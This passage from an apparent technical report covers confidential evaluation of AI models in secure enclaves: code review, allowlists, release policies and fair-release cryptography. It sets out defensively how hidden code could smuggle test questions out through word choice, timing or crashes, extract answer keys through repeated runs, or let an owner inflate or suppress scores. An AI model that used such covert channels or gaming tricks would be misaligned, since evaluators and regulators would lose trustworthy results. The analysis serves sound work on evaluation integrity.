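Each side also has to write code that works with an asset it can't see. In the 2024 pilot by Trask and colleagues, the researcher therefore wrote the evaluation against mocks, or invented stand-ins. The researcher also submitted explicit policies on inputs, outputs and running conditions, which both sides reviewed along with the code.

OpenMined, the non-profit that led the pilot, had used a similar method before. According to *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, the non-profit gave four outside researchers access to online platforms' internal recommender systems. The researchers developed code on synthetic data and ran it remotely. OpenMined deployed its software at DailyMotion and LinkedIn. Its open-source software, PySyft, can also keep the prototyping machine physically disconnected from the machine that runs the approved code,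 as OpenMined's *When data sharing is a Problem, PySyft 0.9 is the Solution* describes.

Mocks protect data but don't hide code. The reviewers in the 2024 pilot read the whole evaluation program, and the model's architecture was fully visible. This did no harm because the model was GPT-2, which is public. Trask and colleagues listed hiding the architecture as future work.

A successful run on mocks is also weak evidence of what the code will do with the real assets. Suppose the owner adds a line that copies the questions into the log only when the weights file is larger than one gigabyte. The line would never run during tests with a small mock model, so a reviewer would notice it only by reading the code.

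The mock can reveal confidential information. For example, a mock test set of 400 four-option chemistry questions shows the model owner the subject and format of the real one. If the model uses a standard interface, the parties can avoid this by naming the interface and skipping the mock.

### Outside reviewers and public logs

If the other side may not read all of the code, the owner can give the complete source to a third-party reviewer under a non-disclosure agreement, and the reviewer reports whether the code leaks anything. Under the transparency framework, such a review counts only if the reviewer can inspect the component, the reviewer signs a statement that identifies both the component and the reviewer, and users can confirm that the running version is the reviewed one.

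The framework cites an outside audit of AWS's Nitro architecture that offered no technical guarantee that the audited designs matched the ones in production. For a secret forward pass (the computation that turns a question into the model's next word), the reviewer should therefore build the code from the source it read and sign the resulting hash, so that the enclave can refuse to load anything else.

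The evaluator still has to trust the reviewer's skill and independence. The owner may be paying for the review, and the non-disclosure agreement may stop the reviewer from explaining a doubtful passage. The review also adds one more organisation that could leak the owner's code.

Replacing the human reviewer with software would remove that last risk. A forum post, *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, proposes running an open-source language model in an enclave to audit AI companies. Here, such a model could read the secret code, output a verdict and be erased when the enclave shuts down. But a dishonest owner could download the same model and privately revise harmful code until it passed. For now, the model would be better as an extra check on a human reviewer than as a substitute.

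A transparency log makes reviews and versions harder to fake afterwards. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, a set of public logs that let a website's owner spot certificates that somebody else obtained in its name. For enclave software, the process would run as follows:

1. The builder adds the hash of each release to the log.
2. Reviewers add their signed statements about that hash.
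3. The owner and the evaluator refuse any measurement that the log does not contain.
4. Anyone can watch the log for releases that nobody has reviewed.

The log needs only the code's hash, so it can also cover secret code. It mainly helps people who come later, and adds little protection on the day of the test because both parties already compare measurements. A regulator who reads that a model scored 287 out of 400 could look up the harness, see who reviewed it and find out whether anyone has reported a flaw since. The log would also preserve evidence if a builder showed reviewers one version and gave a particular evaluator another.

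A log doesn't show whether software is good or bad, and there is little evidence on how often this kind of openness exposes a backdoor. In the experiment behind the transparency framework, more than 800 non-experts reported how comfortable they would be sharing data at different levels of transparency. Their comfort rose with transparency, but this result doesn't show whether the systems deserved their trust.

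### Redacted code that may call only listed operations

Trask and colleagues propose a way to approve code without anyone reading the secret part. They observe that a program can be split into smaller and smaller functions until each is too basic to be secret. For example, adding two tensors, the tables of numbers on which models compute, is not proprietary. The secret is which operations the model combines and in what order.

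The model owner shows the evaluator most of its inference code and redacts the rest. Software in the enclave checks that the redacted part calls only functions on an agreed allowlist, none of which can use the network. The evaluator can redact its grading code under the same rule. PySyft handles submission and approval, and the syft-restrict library checks the redactions.

A program can't open a network connection by arithmetic alone. It has to call a function that requests one from the operating system. If no function on the list makes that request, no sequence, loop or nesting of those functions can make it either. The same reasoning covers writing to a disk. Because it holds however long or strange the hidden code is, the evaluator can approve the code on these two points without reading it.

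The argument depends on two conditions, and the first is that every function on the list is harmless. Deep learning libraries do more than arithmetic. PyTorch, for instance, can also save and load files, and for years its loading function by default ran code hidden in the file. The parties therefore have to approve functions one at a time rather than whole libraries.

The second condition is that the checker knows which function each call will reach. This is difficult in Python, the usual language for this work, because a program can reassign names as it runs, or build a function's name from pieces of text and look it up. Even a plus sign runs whatever code the object's author has attached to it. The documentation for Apache Groovy's *SecureASTCustomizer*, which restricts Groovy source code, warns that the tool is "not a sandbox and not a security boundary", because it cannot constrain what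 permitted code does at runtime. A checker for redacted Python has to reject every feature that could hide a call. Trask and colleagues do not explain how syft-restrict does this and report no attempt to bypass it.

An older system shows how to check the finished machine code instead. Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Practical and Efficient in-Enclave Verification of Privacy Compliance*, consider a company that wants to run a secret program on a customer's data. Their system, DEFLECTION, splits the work in two:

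1. The company compiles its program with a special compiler, which inserts a small safety check before each risky operation, such as writing to memory or jumping to another part of the program.
2. A public verifier inside the enclave, which both sides have attested, follows every path through the compiled program and confirms that the checks are in place.
3. If any check is missing, the verifier rejects the program. Otherwise the program runs, and the checks stop it if it tries to write outside the enclave.

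The customer never sees the program and has to trust only the verifier, which has about 2,000 lines, and not the compiler. The full set of checks slowed programs by 20% on average. Liu and colleagues tested the method on ordinary processors with programs such as credit scoring and a web server, so it is unclear how well it would work on GPU code, which does most of a language model's computation.

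Earlier versions of PySyft used neither approach. GitLab's *CVE-2026-31220* (2026), an entry in a database of software flaws, covers versions up to 0.9.5. These versions had an approval step but did not check submitted code for dangerous operations, and ran approved code inside the server process without proper isolation. The entry rates the flaw 9.8 out of 10 for severity. An approver who overlooked one line could have given the submitter control of the whole server, including the other side's secrets. The Gemini pilot used a 0.10 version, which the entry does not cover.

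### What confined code can still send out

Code without a network connection can still leak data through its output. A redacted forward pass receives the 400 questions in plain text and controls every word of the model's answers. It could repeat a question in an answer, or scramble it to look like nonsense. More discreetly, it could choose between two equally natural words to signal a zero or a one. These methods need only ordinary arithmetic, which would pass the allowlist.

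Suppose each answer is 200 tokens (words or parts of words) long and the hidden code can signal one bit per token. The 400 answers can then carry 80,000 bits, enough for 25 uncompressed questions of 400 characters each. Whether this matters depends on who receives the results, and in Trask and colleagues' design the parties can choose the recipients.

| What the owner receives | The most that hidden inference code can tell it through the results |
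|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing |
| The total score out of 400 | Less than 9 bits |
| A right or wrong mark for each question | 400 bits, or about 50 characters |
| The full answers | Potentially the whole test set |

If only the evaluator receives the answers, any smuggled questions return to the organisation that wrote them, and they become a problem only if the evaluator later publishes the answers or shares them with the owner. In the middle rows, smuggling also lowers the model's score, because the model has to get questions wrong on purpose to signal through marks. The owner would usually prefer the better score.

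The evaluator's redacted grading code could leak the owner's information. The code receives the model's answers, so if the owner has agreed to release only a score, it could hide text from the answers in the score's decimal places. Code that handles the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, can leak much more about the model than code that handles only text. McCann-Sayles and Verma describe an evaluation design, from the Brussels think tank Pour Demain, that lets the evaluator capture these activations.

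Hidden code can also signal without using the results. To send a one, it could multiply some large tables unnecessarily, so that the answer takes slightly longer. The host can't read the enclave's memory, but it can see how long the work takes. If the host is also the model owner, as in the Gemini pilot, the owner can receive these signals even when only the evaluator receives the results. DEFLECTION, by Liu and colleagues, includes measures against such covert signals. Removing these measures and the related side-channel protection reduces the average slowdown from 20% to about 10%.

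### Approving a redacted forward pass

Suppose the owner submits 2,000 lines of inference code and redacts the 150-line function that computes one layer of the model. An engineer at the evaluator has to decide whether to approve the code before the 400 questions enter the enclave.

The reviewer can read all 1,850 lines outside the redacted function. They load the weights, split each question into tokens, call the redacted function once per layer, pick the next token and pass the finished answer to the grader. For the redacted function, she sees its inputs and outputs, its hash, and a checker's report that it calls only operations on a permitted list. She reads the list and removes an operation that saves tables to disk.

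She also checks whether the hidden function can store data between calls. If it can, it could collect questions throughout the test and release them all in the last answer. She asks the owner to change the public code so that it runs the function in a fresh, sandboxed process for each question. The function can then leak at most the question it is answering.

The engineer can infer a good deal about the model from what remains visible. The loop runs 80 times, so the model has 80 layers. The shape of the input gives the width of each layer. The encrypted weights take up 140 gigabytes, and the public code shows two bytes per number, so the model has about 70 billion parameters. The owner could hide some of this by padding the file and redacting the loop too, but that would leave less to check.

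The evaluator must still trust that the checker has no flaw, that the hidden function won't vary its timing, and that this function computes the same model customers use. The function might include an extra step that improves test answers but that the owner would never pay to run for the public. An allowlist wouldn't catch this step, because it only restricts where data can go and the step sends nothing out.

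She can reduce these doubts without seeing the 150 lines. She can run some public questions both in the enclave and through the owner's commercial API, then compare the answers. A large difference would need an explanation, but similar answers would not rule out special treatment of the secret questions. She can also insist that only the evaluator receives the answers and that an independent cloud company runs the machine. Under those terms the questions seem reasonably safe, provided the checker works. The score is less certain, because the evaluator still has to take the owner's word, or a third-party reviewer's, that the hidden function is the ordinary one.

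### When the code changes

Even a bug fix changes the hash, so the engineer has to approve the code again. She can compare the two versions of the public lines and read only what has changed. For the redacted function, she sees only a new hash and another report from the checker, so she can't tell a corrected typo from a complete rewrite. A third-party reviewer who kept the previous version could read just the difference, so it helps to use the same reviewer each time. The engineer can also rerun a fixed set of public questions and look for unexpected changes.

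Frequent reapproval takes a lot of time. In the 2024 pilot, creating and approving a five-question test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call, and only 71 seconds of that was spent moving the data and running the code. Trask and colleagues conclude that legal agreements and code review now delay such evaluations more than computing speed does.

The two organisations may also be running different versions of the shared software. *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* lists this among the practical problems OpenMined has met. The organisations can avoid it by freezing every version for the length of a project, but if someone discovers a security flaw, both sides have to review the patched version promptly and withdraw approval from the old one.

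Approvals can also limit how often code runs. One PySyft policy lets approved code run once, and OpenMined's *Syft Code Policies* shows how to extend it to a fixed number of runs. An evaluator who plans to test three versions of a model could approve one harness for three runs, as long as the count survives a restart of the enclave.

A party that finds it too slow to approve the hash of each new version can instead approve a signing key and accept any version signed with it. Updates then need no new review. But if the model owner holds the key, the evaluator has in effect approved every future version unread, including one that copies the evaluator's questions. The key would be safer with a third-party reviewer, or split so that each new version needs signatures from both sides.

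## Deciding which results may leave and who signs them

Code that both sides have approved must still output a result, and that result depends on both the secret weights and the secret questions. A score of 287 out of 400, for example, reveals a little about each. Noninterference, the strictest definition of confidentiality in computer security, forbids public outputs from depending on secret inputs at all, so an enclave that obeyed it could never report a score.

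Programming-language researchers met the same problem with password checkers, which reveal at every failed login that the guess was wrong. They call a deliberate release of secret information declassification. *Declassification* (Sabelfeld and Sands, 2009) sorts release rules by what information leaves, who controls the release, where in the system it happens and when. A rule that covers only one of these can fail. In their example, a shop may reveal at most four digits of a credit card number at each purchase. The rule doesn't determine who picks the digits, so an attacker can ask for different ones each time and collect the whole number.

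### What a result can carry

Sabelfeld and Sands describe an observer's knowledge by grouping the possible secrets that the observer can't tell apart. Learning only whether a secret number is odd or even splits the numbers into two groups and reveals one bit. An output with n possible values splits the secrets into at most n groups, so it reveals at most log₂ n bits.

For the 400 questions, a count of correct answers can carry at most log₂ 401, or about 8.6 bits, while a list of passes and fails can carry up to 400 bits. These limits hold even if the hidden code is malicious, provided the enclave can send nothing else.

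A limit on the number of bits that leave doesn't determine which bits leave. The count is far too small to hold even one question, but a single bit could confirm that the test set includes a question the model's owner found in an old API log. The owner's hidden code would only have to answer badly whenever it recognised that question.

Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, restrict the content as well. The programmer marks the exact expressions that may leave, and the program must reveal nothing beyond their values. Let f(W, T) be the score of model W on test set T, and Out(W, T) everything the owner can observe. The owner already knows W, so the condition for the owner is:

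f(W, T) = f(W, T′) ⇒ Out(W, T) = Out(W, T′)

Two test sets on which the model gets the same score must look identical to the model's owner. A matching condition protects the weights from the evaluator.

Sabelfeld and Myers's main example is a program that may publish only the average of n secret salaries. If an attacker overwrites every salary with a copy of one employee's, the program publishes that person's pay. They prevent this with a checker that rejects any program that changes a variable before using it in a release. The equivalent rule in an enclave is that nothing may rewrite the questions or answers between decryption and grading.

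An evaluator can get a similar effect without changing the program by submitting 400 copies of one question. If the model samples its answers at random, the score estimates how likely the model is to give one particular answer, with a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points. The owner has then released an estimate of a single output probability instead of the agreed average over a broad test. Public code in the harness can reject exact duplicates, though it would miss reworded ones.

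### Who controls the release

*A Decentralized Model for Information Flow Control* (Myers and Liskov, 1997) deals with data owned by several parties who distrust each other. Every piece of data has a label that lists its owners and the readers each owner permits. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result keeps the restrictions of both, and only readers on every owner's list may see it. Each owner can add readers to its own list but not to anyone else's.

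For the score, the model owner's list of permitted readers might contain only the owner, and the evaluator's list only the evaluator. No reader is on both lists, so at first nobody may read the score. The evaluator can read it once the owner adds the evaluator to its list, and a regulator can read it only if both add the regulator.

In *Decentralized Delimited Release*, Magazinius, Askarov and Sabelfeld have each party list the exact expressions it would allow to leave, and the system releases only what all the lists permit. If the owner would allow every mark to leave but the evaluator would allow only the total, then only the total leaves.

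Control also includes indirect influence. Zdancewic and Myers introduced robust declassification, and *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness* (Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, 2006) extends it to ordinary programs. In a robust system, an attacker who interferes learns no more than one who only watches, because interference can't change what the system releases or whether it releases anything.

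No evaluation can fully meet this condition, because the evaluator chooses the questions and so affects what comes out about the model. Myers and colleagues allow for such cases with an explicit step, called endorsement, at which a program starts to treat untrusted data as trusted. In an evaluation, the commitments and the code approval can play this role. They fix each party's influence before anyone has seen a result, and neither party should have any further influence after that.

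Robustness doesn't limit how much information leaves. A program that always publishes all 400 questions is robust if no attacker can affect it. For this reason, Askarov and Sabelfeld argue in *Localized Delimited Release* for combining defences along the different dimensions. The proofs behind these rules cover much simpler programs than a model server. Myers and colleagues prove theirs for a small sequential language, and Magazinius and colleagues built a prototype for a small subset of JavaScript. The definitions carry over to an enclave, but the proofs don't cover Python running on a GPU.

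### Where and when it leaves

Sabelfeld and Sands describe systems in which secret information can reach the public only through one designated component, the declassifier. An evaluation enclave can use the same layout. The model server and the grader have no network access and pass their outputs to a short public program, the release gate. The grader sends the gate a zero or one for each question and the gate adds them up, so a hidden grader cannot encode text in the decimal places of a score.

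The gate should send the score only after the hashes have matched and the harness has graded all 400 questions. It should not send a running total, because anyone watching it could work out the mark for every question. If the total rises from 211 to 212 after question 300, for example, the model got question 300 right.

Code that runs after the release needs the same controls. Sabelfeld and Sands warn of "trailing attacks", in which a program makes its permitted release and then leaks something else. Some definitions of security do not rule out these attacks because they constrain the program only up to its last permitted release. The enclave should shut down immediately after the release, without running a clean-up script that can reach the network.

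### A release policy for 400 questions

A policy for the running example could look like this, with five categories of 80 questions each.

| Item | What may leave | Recipient | Most it can carry in one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | A whole number from 0 to 400 | Owner and evaluator | 8.6 bits |
| Category scores | Five whole numbers from 0 to 80 | Evaluator | 31.7 bits |
| Mark for each question | Pass or fail | Evaluator | 400 bits |
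| Raw answers | Full text | Evaluator | No useful limit |
| Public result | Score rounded to the nearest 20 | Anyone | 4.4 bits |
| Status | Completed, input rejected or run failed | Owner and evaluator | 1.6 bits |
| Logs and error text | Nothing | Nobody | 0 |
| Time of release | An hour agreed in advance | Everyone, including the host | 0 |

Each category needs a minimum number of questions, because the score for a one-question category reveals the result on that question. Categories also need neutral names, because the model owner could learn what the test covers from a field called "nerve agent synthesis".

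The limits apply to each run, so the policy must also fix the number of runs. Suppose it releases only a pass or fail against a threshold, but lets the recipient choose the threshold each time. Nine runs are then enough to find the exact score if it has at most 512 possible values, because each yes-or-no answer can halve the remaining range. Sabelfeld and Myers describe the same attack on an electronic wallet that reveals only whether it holds enough money for a purchase. The attacker learns the balance bit by bit by choosing the price of each purchase.

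Repeated runs are most dangerous when the owner sees the mark for each question. On a test of 400 questions with four options each, the owner can submit code that always answers A, then code that always answers B, then C. The marks from these three runs reveal the whole answer key, because any question marked wrong all three times has the answer D. A later version could then look up each answer by the question's position and score 400 without understanding any of the questions. An owner who sees only total scores would need at least 93 runs to extract the key, because the key contains 800 bits and each total has only 401 possible values. Shuffling the questions for every run makes a stolen key much harder to use.

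A run's timing can also leak information, which is easy to overlook. Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, follows Lampson's 1973 distinction between legitimate channels, such as files and network messages, and covert ones, such as execution time and power consumption. If a run can finish at any second within an hour, its finishing time can carry up to 11.8 bits, more than the score itself. The gate can hold the result until the agreed time, but the host can still see when the processors are busy. Declassification theory offers little help here, because the models in Myers and Liskov and in Myers and colleagues both leave out timing.

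### Free text, crash reports and individual marks

Evaluators often want a written explanation of a failure, particularly in safety tests, where the kind of mistake matters more than the number of mistakes. A fixed field can't hold an explanation, and free text can leak test questions even when its length is capped. A 2,000-character summary has room for five questions of 400 characters each. A human reviewer could spot a copied question but probably not one that a program had encoded in the summary's wording. The parties can replace the text with codes from a fixed list, such as "refused" or "wrong unit", or send the text only to the evaluator, who can write a summary for others.

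Crash reports can leak confidential information even when nobody intends harm. When a Python program fails, it normally prints a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running and ends with an error message. If the harness fails while processing a test question, the message may include the question. If two of the model's tables have incompatible sizes, the message may include those sizes and reveal part of the architecture. In an enclave, the gate should replace every such message with "run failed", and programmers should debug on mock data.

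Even that short message can carry a deliberate signal. Hidden code can crash whenever a certain word appears in a question, so the failure tells the owner that the word is there. Failed runs therefore have to count towards the run limit. Otherwise the owner could ask an unlimited number of these yes-or-no questions.

Requests for marks on individual questions are the hardest to refuse, because researchers need them to find faulty questions or to check whether two models fail on the same ones. Shuffling the marks before release would protect the questions but make the list useless for either purpose, because a randomly ordered list of 287 passes and 113 fails contains no more information than the number 287. In most cases the evaluator can keep the marks and do the analysis itself.

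### Fixing the rule before the run

The release rule has to be final before the enclave decrypts anything, because a party that chooses it afterwards can tailor it to the results. A model owner who sees that the model did well in two of the five categories could propose publishing only those two. There are 31 ways to publish one or more of five categories, so the choice can carry almost five bits of information in addition to the scores.

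The parties can write the policy as a file P and put its hash, h_P = H(P), into the messages that release their keys. The owner encrypts K_W ‖ t ‖ h_P for the enclave, and the evaluator encrypts K_T ‖ h_W ‖ h_P. The enclave hashes the policy it has loaded and stops if either party sent a different hash, so neither the host nor one party alone can replace the policy unnoticed.

This is enough for the enclave, but a regulator who reads the result later has no proof that both parties accepted the rule. Each party therefore signs h_P ‖ h_W ‖ t with its long-term key before the run, and they exchange signatures. Each signature covers the policy, the model and the test set together, so nobody can present it as consent to a different evaluation.

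### Signing the result jointly

When the test ends, the gate produces the result R as the policy prescribes, and the enclave's final report now covers the policy too:

A₂ = Attest(h_W, h_H, t, h_P, n_O, n_E, R)

Anyone who accepts the chip maker's certificates can check that approved software produced the result R from the committed inputs under the agreed policy. This check and the two earlier signatures make R a joint result, with no further action from either party.

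The parties may still want a further step, and there are two common ways to add one. In the simpler version, each party countersigns R and A₂ to confirm receipt. This is useful, but if the agreement makes the result invalid without a countersignature, either party can cancel the result by declining to sign.

The other way is to split the key that opens the result. Before the run, the owner and the evaluator each send the enclave a random share, s_O and s_E. The enclave encrypts the result under K_R = s_O ⊕ s_E, where ⊕ is bitwise XOR, and sends the ciphertext to both. One share reveals nothing about K_R, so neither party can read the result alone. But the party that receives the other's share first can open the result and withhold its own share. Protocols for fair release try to prevent this. If both parties deposit their shares with a regulator before the run, neither can block release by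 later refusing to share, but the regulator can then read the result.

The 2024 pilot and the Gemini pilot both relied on advance approval. In 2024, only the researcher who had written the evaluation received the result. Trask and colleagues mention no fixed result fields or countersignatures in their account of the Gemini pilot.

### Approval after seeing the result

A company might reasonably ask to see a result before it leaves the enclave, because a person looking at the output may notice a leak that the written policy didn't anticipate. Data clean rooms, where companies analyse each other's customer records, often check outputs for this reason.

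The drawback is that one side gets a veto. Suppose five evaluators each test the same model on 400 questions of their own, and the model would answer 70% of such questions correctly. By chance alone, scores will vary around 280 with a standard deviation of about 9. If the owner releases only the best of the five, the published score will average about 291, even though the model is unchanged and the owner has broken no confidentiality rule.

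A veto also removes the results that matter most, because the owner has the strongest reason to block a finding that the model is dangerous. A missing result can itself reveal information. If everyone knows that the owner blocks scores below 250, they can infer that a missing score was below 250. By Myers and colleagues' definition, the release is not robust, because one party decides whether it happens.

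Rules agreed in advance can address most reasons for a veto. An owner may fear that a technical fault, such as a badly loaded weights file, will produce a false low score. To catch this, the harness can start with 50 public questions on which the model's normal score is known, and report an invalid run if the score falls outside an agreed range. Because these questions come first, hidden code can't fail them on purpose to invalidate the run after finding the secret ones difficult. An owner who needs time to fix a dangerous flaw can have an agreed delay of, say, 30 days, after which the result goes out regardless. If the parties still want a person to check the output, that person should work for neither side and should have to record a reason for every refusal.

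### Who should receive the raw answers

An enclave can control who receives a text but not what the recipient does with it. Myers and Liskov start from this weakness in ordinary access control, where anyone allowed to read data can also pass it on. Once the answers leave the enclave in readable form, only contracts restrict their use.

For the evaluator, the model owner is the riskier recipient of results. Written answers often repeat the question or make it easy to guess. The owner also has the weights, so it can calculate how likely the model is to give each recorded answer to each question on a list of suspected ones. Even the bare letters from a multiple-choice test allow this check, if the owner knows which answer belongs to which position.

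The evaluator learns about the model from its answers. This matters little if the model has a public API, because 400 answers of 200 tokens each come to 80,000 tokens, which any paying customer could collect. The owner loses more if the test uses an unreleased model, or a version without safeguards whose answers may contain dangerous instructions. Probabilities for each word would reveal more than the words alone, and an evaluator who only needs a score has no use for them.

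The general design that Trask and colleagues present sends the evaluator aggregate metrics, but in the Gemini pilot, staff at AVERI, the non-profit that ran the AILuminate test, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. This did Google little harm, since the model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, was already on sale. The owner of an unreleased model may prefer that only a grader inside the enclave read the answers, if the evaluator trusts automatic grading for that test.

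Owners reasonably ask for the failures, because they want to fix them. The evaluator can help without releasing any answers. The questions belong to the evaluator alone, so it can disclose ten of them after the run without the owner's consent. The owner can then run those ten on its own model and see what goes wrong. The evaluator has to retire them, but the other 390 remain secret.

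## What proofs show about aborted runs, fair release and disputes

A release rule fixed in advance removes the model owner's formal veto, but anyone who can stop a run can still suppress its result. If the owner also runs the machine and suspects that its model will score 187 out of 400, it can cut the power and report a crash. This is a selective abort, in which someone stops a run or withholds its result because of what the result is or seems likely to be.

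Cryptographers have studied a more general form of this problem since the 1980s, in which parties who distrust each other compute something from their private inputs. Their proofs show how much any protocol can guarantee, with or without enclaves.

### The trusted party that a protocol imitates

The proofs start from an imaginary trusted party, also called an ideal functionality. In the version in *Fairness in an Unfair World* (Choudhuri, Green and colleagues, 2017), each party sends its input to the trusted party. If any input is missing, the trusted party tells everyone there is no result. Otherwise it computes F(x₁, …, xₙ) and sends the answer to everyone. In an evaluation, the inputs are the weights W and the test set T, and F computes the score.

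A real protocol Π is secure if a cheat can achieve nothing against it that a cheat could not also achieve against the trusted party. Formally, for every efficient adversary A that attacks Π, there must be an efficient adversary Sim in the ideal world, called the simulator, such that

IDEAL(Sim, F) ≈ REAL(A, Π)

Each side is the joint output of all the parties, and ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two sides apart. A cheating party in the ideal world sees only the result, so a protocol that meets this condition reveals nothing beyond that.

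Even a perfect trusted party cannot prevent all cheating. Dishonest parties may send it any input, so the owner can submit a model that it never sells. The definition also covers only one computation at a time, so an owner who can call the trusted party five times can choose among five correct results.

Definitions differ in how a computation may end:

- With guaranteed output, nobody can prevent the honest parties from getting the result.
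- With fairness, either everyone gets the result or nobody does. Cohen, Haitner and colleagues (2021), in *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation*, describe a fair protocol as one that a cheat can abort only before learning anything new.
- With security with abort, the cheat receives the result first and then decides whether the others may have it.

Under security with abort, the owner can see the result of 187 and withhold it from the evaluator. Under fairness, the owner can still stop the run, but only before learning the result.

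### The attested-execution model

Pass, Shi and Tramèr (2017), in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors*, worked out how close an enclave comes to the trusted party. They describe an idealised chip with three operations:

- getpk gives anyone the manufacturer's public key.
- install(prog) creates an enclave for the program prog and returns a random identifier, eid.
- resume(eid, inp) runs the program on the input inp and the enclave's stored memory, saves the new memory, and returns the output outp with a signature over the session, eid, prog and outp.

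One manufacturer's key signs for every chip in the world, and a signature does not show which chip produced it.

The signature covers the program and the output but not the input, so an evaluation's final report must include hashes of the model and the test set in its output. Pass and colleagues assume that the enclave's memory persists between calls and that the machine's operator cannot rewind it. They use this to prove that a hospital could give a server a database that answers statistical queries until a privacy budget runs out and then stops permanently. A limit on evaluation runs would work the same way, but only if real enclaves had such a memory.

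Pass and colleagues do not claim that any chip on sale meets their model. The theorems hold as long as attackers can do only what the chip's designers expected. Under that assumption, the results depend on who has a chip and whether it contains a clock that the operator cannot alter.

| Who has a chip | Without a trusted clock | With a trusted clock |
|---|---|---|
| Both parties | Secure two-party computation, but no general fairness | Any function, with a bounded delay between the two parties' results |
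| One party | No secure computation by this standard unless the parties add a trusted setup | No general fairness, though a fair coin toss becomes possible with the setup |

"Secure" here means universally composable, a demanding standard under which the proof still holds while any other programs run at the same time.

The negative result for a single chip, which surprised Pass and colleagues, arises because all protocols share the manufacturer's key, so a signed report from one run is also evidence outside it. A dishonest party without a chip can show the report to outsiders as proof that someone with a chip took part. The ideal trusted party never gives out such proof, and the simulator can't forge it. Losing deniability would matter in a secret negotiation, but it does little harm in an evaluation, where the parties want a report that outsiders can check. The theorem does not describe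 a way to steal the weights or the questions.

The added setup is a public reference string from a trusted authority, which could be the chip maker. With it, Pass and colleagues prove a protocol secure for several clients without chips and one server that has one. This is close to the running example, in which the owner and the evaluator both rent a cloud company's machine. The enclave sends each client an attested list of the encrypted inputs it has received, and each client checks that its own is there. The clients then confirm with each other that they have the same enclave identifier, and the enclave computes nothing until they all agree. This confirmation prevents the server from starting two enclaves and connecting one client to each. The owner and the evaluator could easily copy this step by comparing the enclave's public key over the phone.

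The programs in these proofs contain a deliberate back door, because the simulator has to be able to make an enclave sign an output of its choice. In the protocol for two chips, the final step accepts an extra value v, and if v is not empty, the enclave signs v instead of the true result. Honest parties leave v empty. Within the protocol, a dishonest party that sets v deceives only itself, since each party reads the result from its own enclave. But the owner could have its enclave sign "400 out of 400" and show that to a regulator, so a regulator who had read the code would have to disregard every report from that enclave. A harness whose results must convince outsiders has to leave the back door out, and then the published proof no longer covers the harness exactly.

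### When an enclave loses secrecy but not integrity

These results assume that nobody can look inside the enclave, but researchers have repeatedly found side channels, such as timing differences, through which enclaves leak. *Sealed-Glass Proofs* (Tramer, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) therefore models an enclave in which the chip still runs the right program and signs the right output, but other software on the machine can see all of the program's secrets.

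Much is still possible with a leaky enclave if the party with the secret also runs the machine, because the leak then shows that party only its own secrets. Tramer and colleagues used this to build a marketplace for software flaws, in which an enclave checks the flaw being sold and a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, handles the payment. The marketplace achieves fair exchange and protects sellers from buyers who withdraw a bounty unfairly.

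An evaluation has two secrets, the test questions and the model weights, so at least one side relies on the enclave for confidentiality no matter who hosts it. Suppose the model owner hosts the run in a glass enclave, whose contents the host can read but not change. The owner sees all 400 questions, but the score from that run is still correct because the owner committed to its weights beforehand and the chip signs the result. The evaluator has lost a test set, which it can rewrite. If the evaluator hosts the run instead, the weights leak, and the owner can't make them secret again. On this reasoning, the owner should host. However, an owner who can watch the answers come in can also stop the run when the score looks bad.

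All of this depends on the chip's signing key staying secret. Pass and colleagues, who study the same kind of enclave, point out that designers then need to protect only the attestation code against side channels. If an attacker obtains the key, the enclave loses its integrity as well.

### Why one side can always stop first

Cleve (1986) proved in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips* that two parties who exchange messages cannot even toss a fair coin if one of them may cheat. The result holds whatever cryptography they use.

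Two computers, A and B, exchange messages for r rounds, and then each outputs a bit. The protocol is ε-consistent if the two bits agree with probability at least ½ + ε. At every point, each computer can work out its fallback bit, which is the bit it would output if the other went silent immediately. A's fallback bits are a₁, a₂, … and B's are b₀, b₁, ….

Before the first message, the fallback bits a₁ and b₀ are independent, so they agree only by chance. At the end, they agree with probability at least ½ + ε. The agreement must therefore rise somewhere in between, and at that point one computer has information about the outcome that the other doesn't have yet. Suppose A has this advantage in round i and is trying to bias the coin toward 0. A computes aᵢ before sending its message. If aᵢ is 0, A sends the message and then quits, which leaves B with bᵢ. If aᵢ is 1, A quits without sending it,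 and B has to fall back on the older bit bᵢ₋₁.

Cleve lists 4r + 1 cheating strategies of this kind and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one of them must achieve that bias. If the two bits always agree, ε is ½. One of the strategies can then shift the other side's coin by at least 1.2 percentage points in a ten-round protocol and by at least 0.0125 percentage points in a thousand-round protocol. Adding rounds can reduce the advantage but cannot eliminate it.

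The result also rules out a general method for computing every function fairly, because two parties who had one could fairly combine two random bits into one, which would be a fair coin. *On Fairness in Secure Computation* (Gordon, 2010) shows that some functions can still be computed fairly, even when half or more of the parties are malicious. Pass and colleagues add that enclaves without trusted clocks do not make a general method possible, because a party can still cut an enclave's connection at the wrong moment.

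Cleve's theorem also applies to larger groups when at least half the members cheat. When fewer cheat, fair protocols exist. If the owner, the evaluator and an independent host all take part and only one cheats, the other two can in principle enforce a result. If the host belongs to the owner, as in the Gemini pilot, there are only two parties and the theorem applies.

Trusted clocks can make the release of results fairer when both parties have enclaves. In the protocol by Pass and colleagues, the two enclaves exchange inputs, and each computes the result but withholds it from its user. Both are set to release it after 2^λ rounds, where λ is a security setting such as 128, which in practice means never. The enclaves then take turns sending acknowledgements, and each one that arrives halves the receiver's waiting time. After λ turns, both sides release the result. If one party disconnects when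 its own result is an hour away, the other waits at most two hours.

Choudhuri and colleagues object that a cheating party chooses when to cheat and so controls the delay. That could be serious for a price-sensitive figure, but an evaluator can usually wait two hours for a score. The bigger obstacle is that both enclaves receive both inputs, so the owner's weights would be on a machine in the evaluator's building.

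### Settling for partial fairness

Gordon and Katz (2010), in *Partial Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation*, accept a small, fixed chance of unfairness. They call a protocol 1/p-secure if a test can distinguish it from the ideal world with an advantage of at most about 1/p. The protocol hides the moment at which the true result appears:

1. A preliminary computation picks a secret round i* between 1 and r. It prepares a list of values for each party that are fakes before i* and the true result from i* onwards, and splits every value into two random shares.
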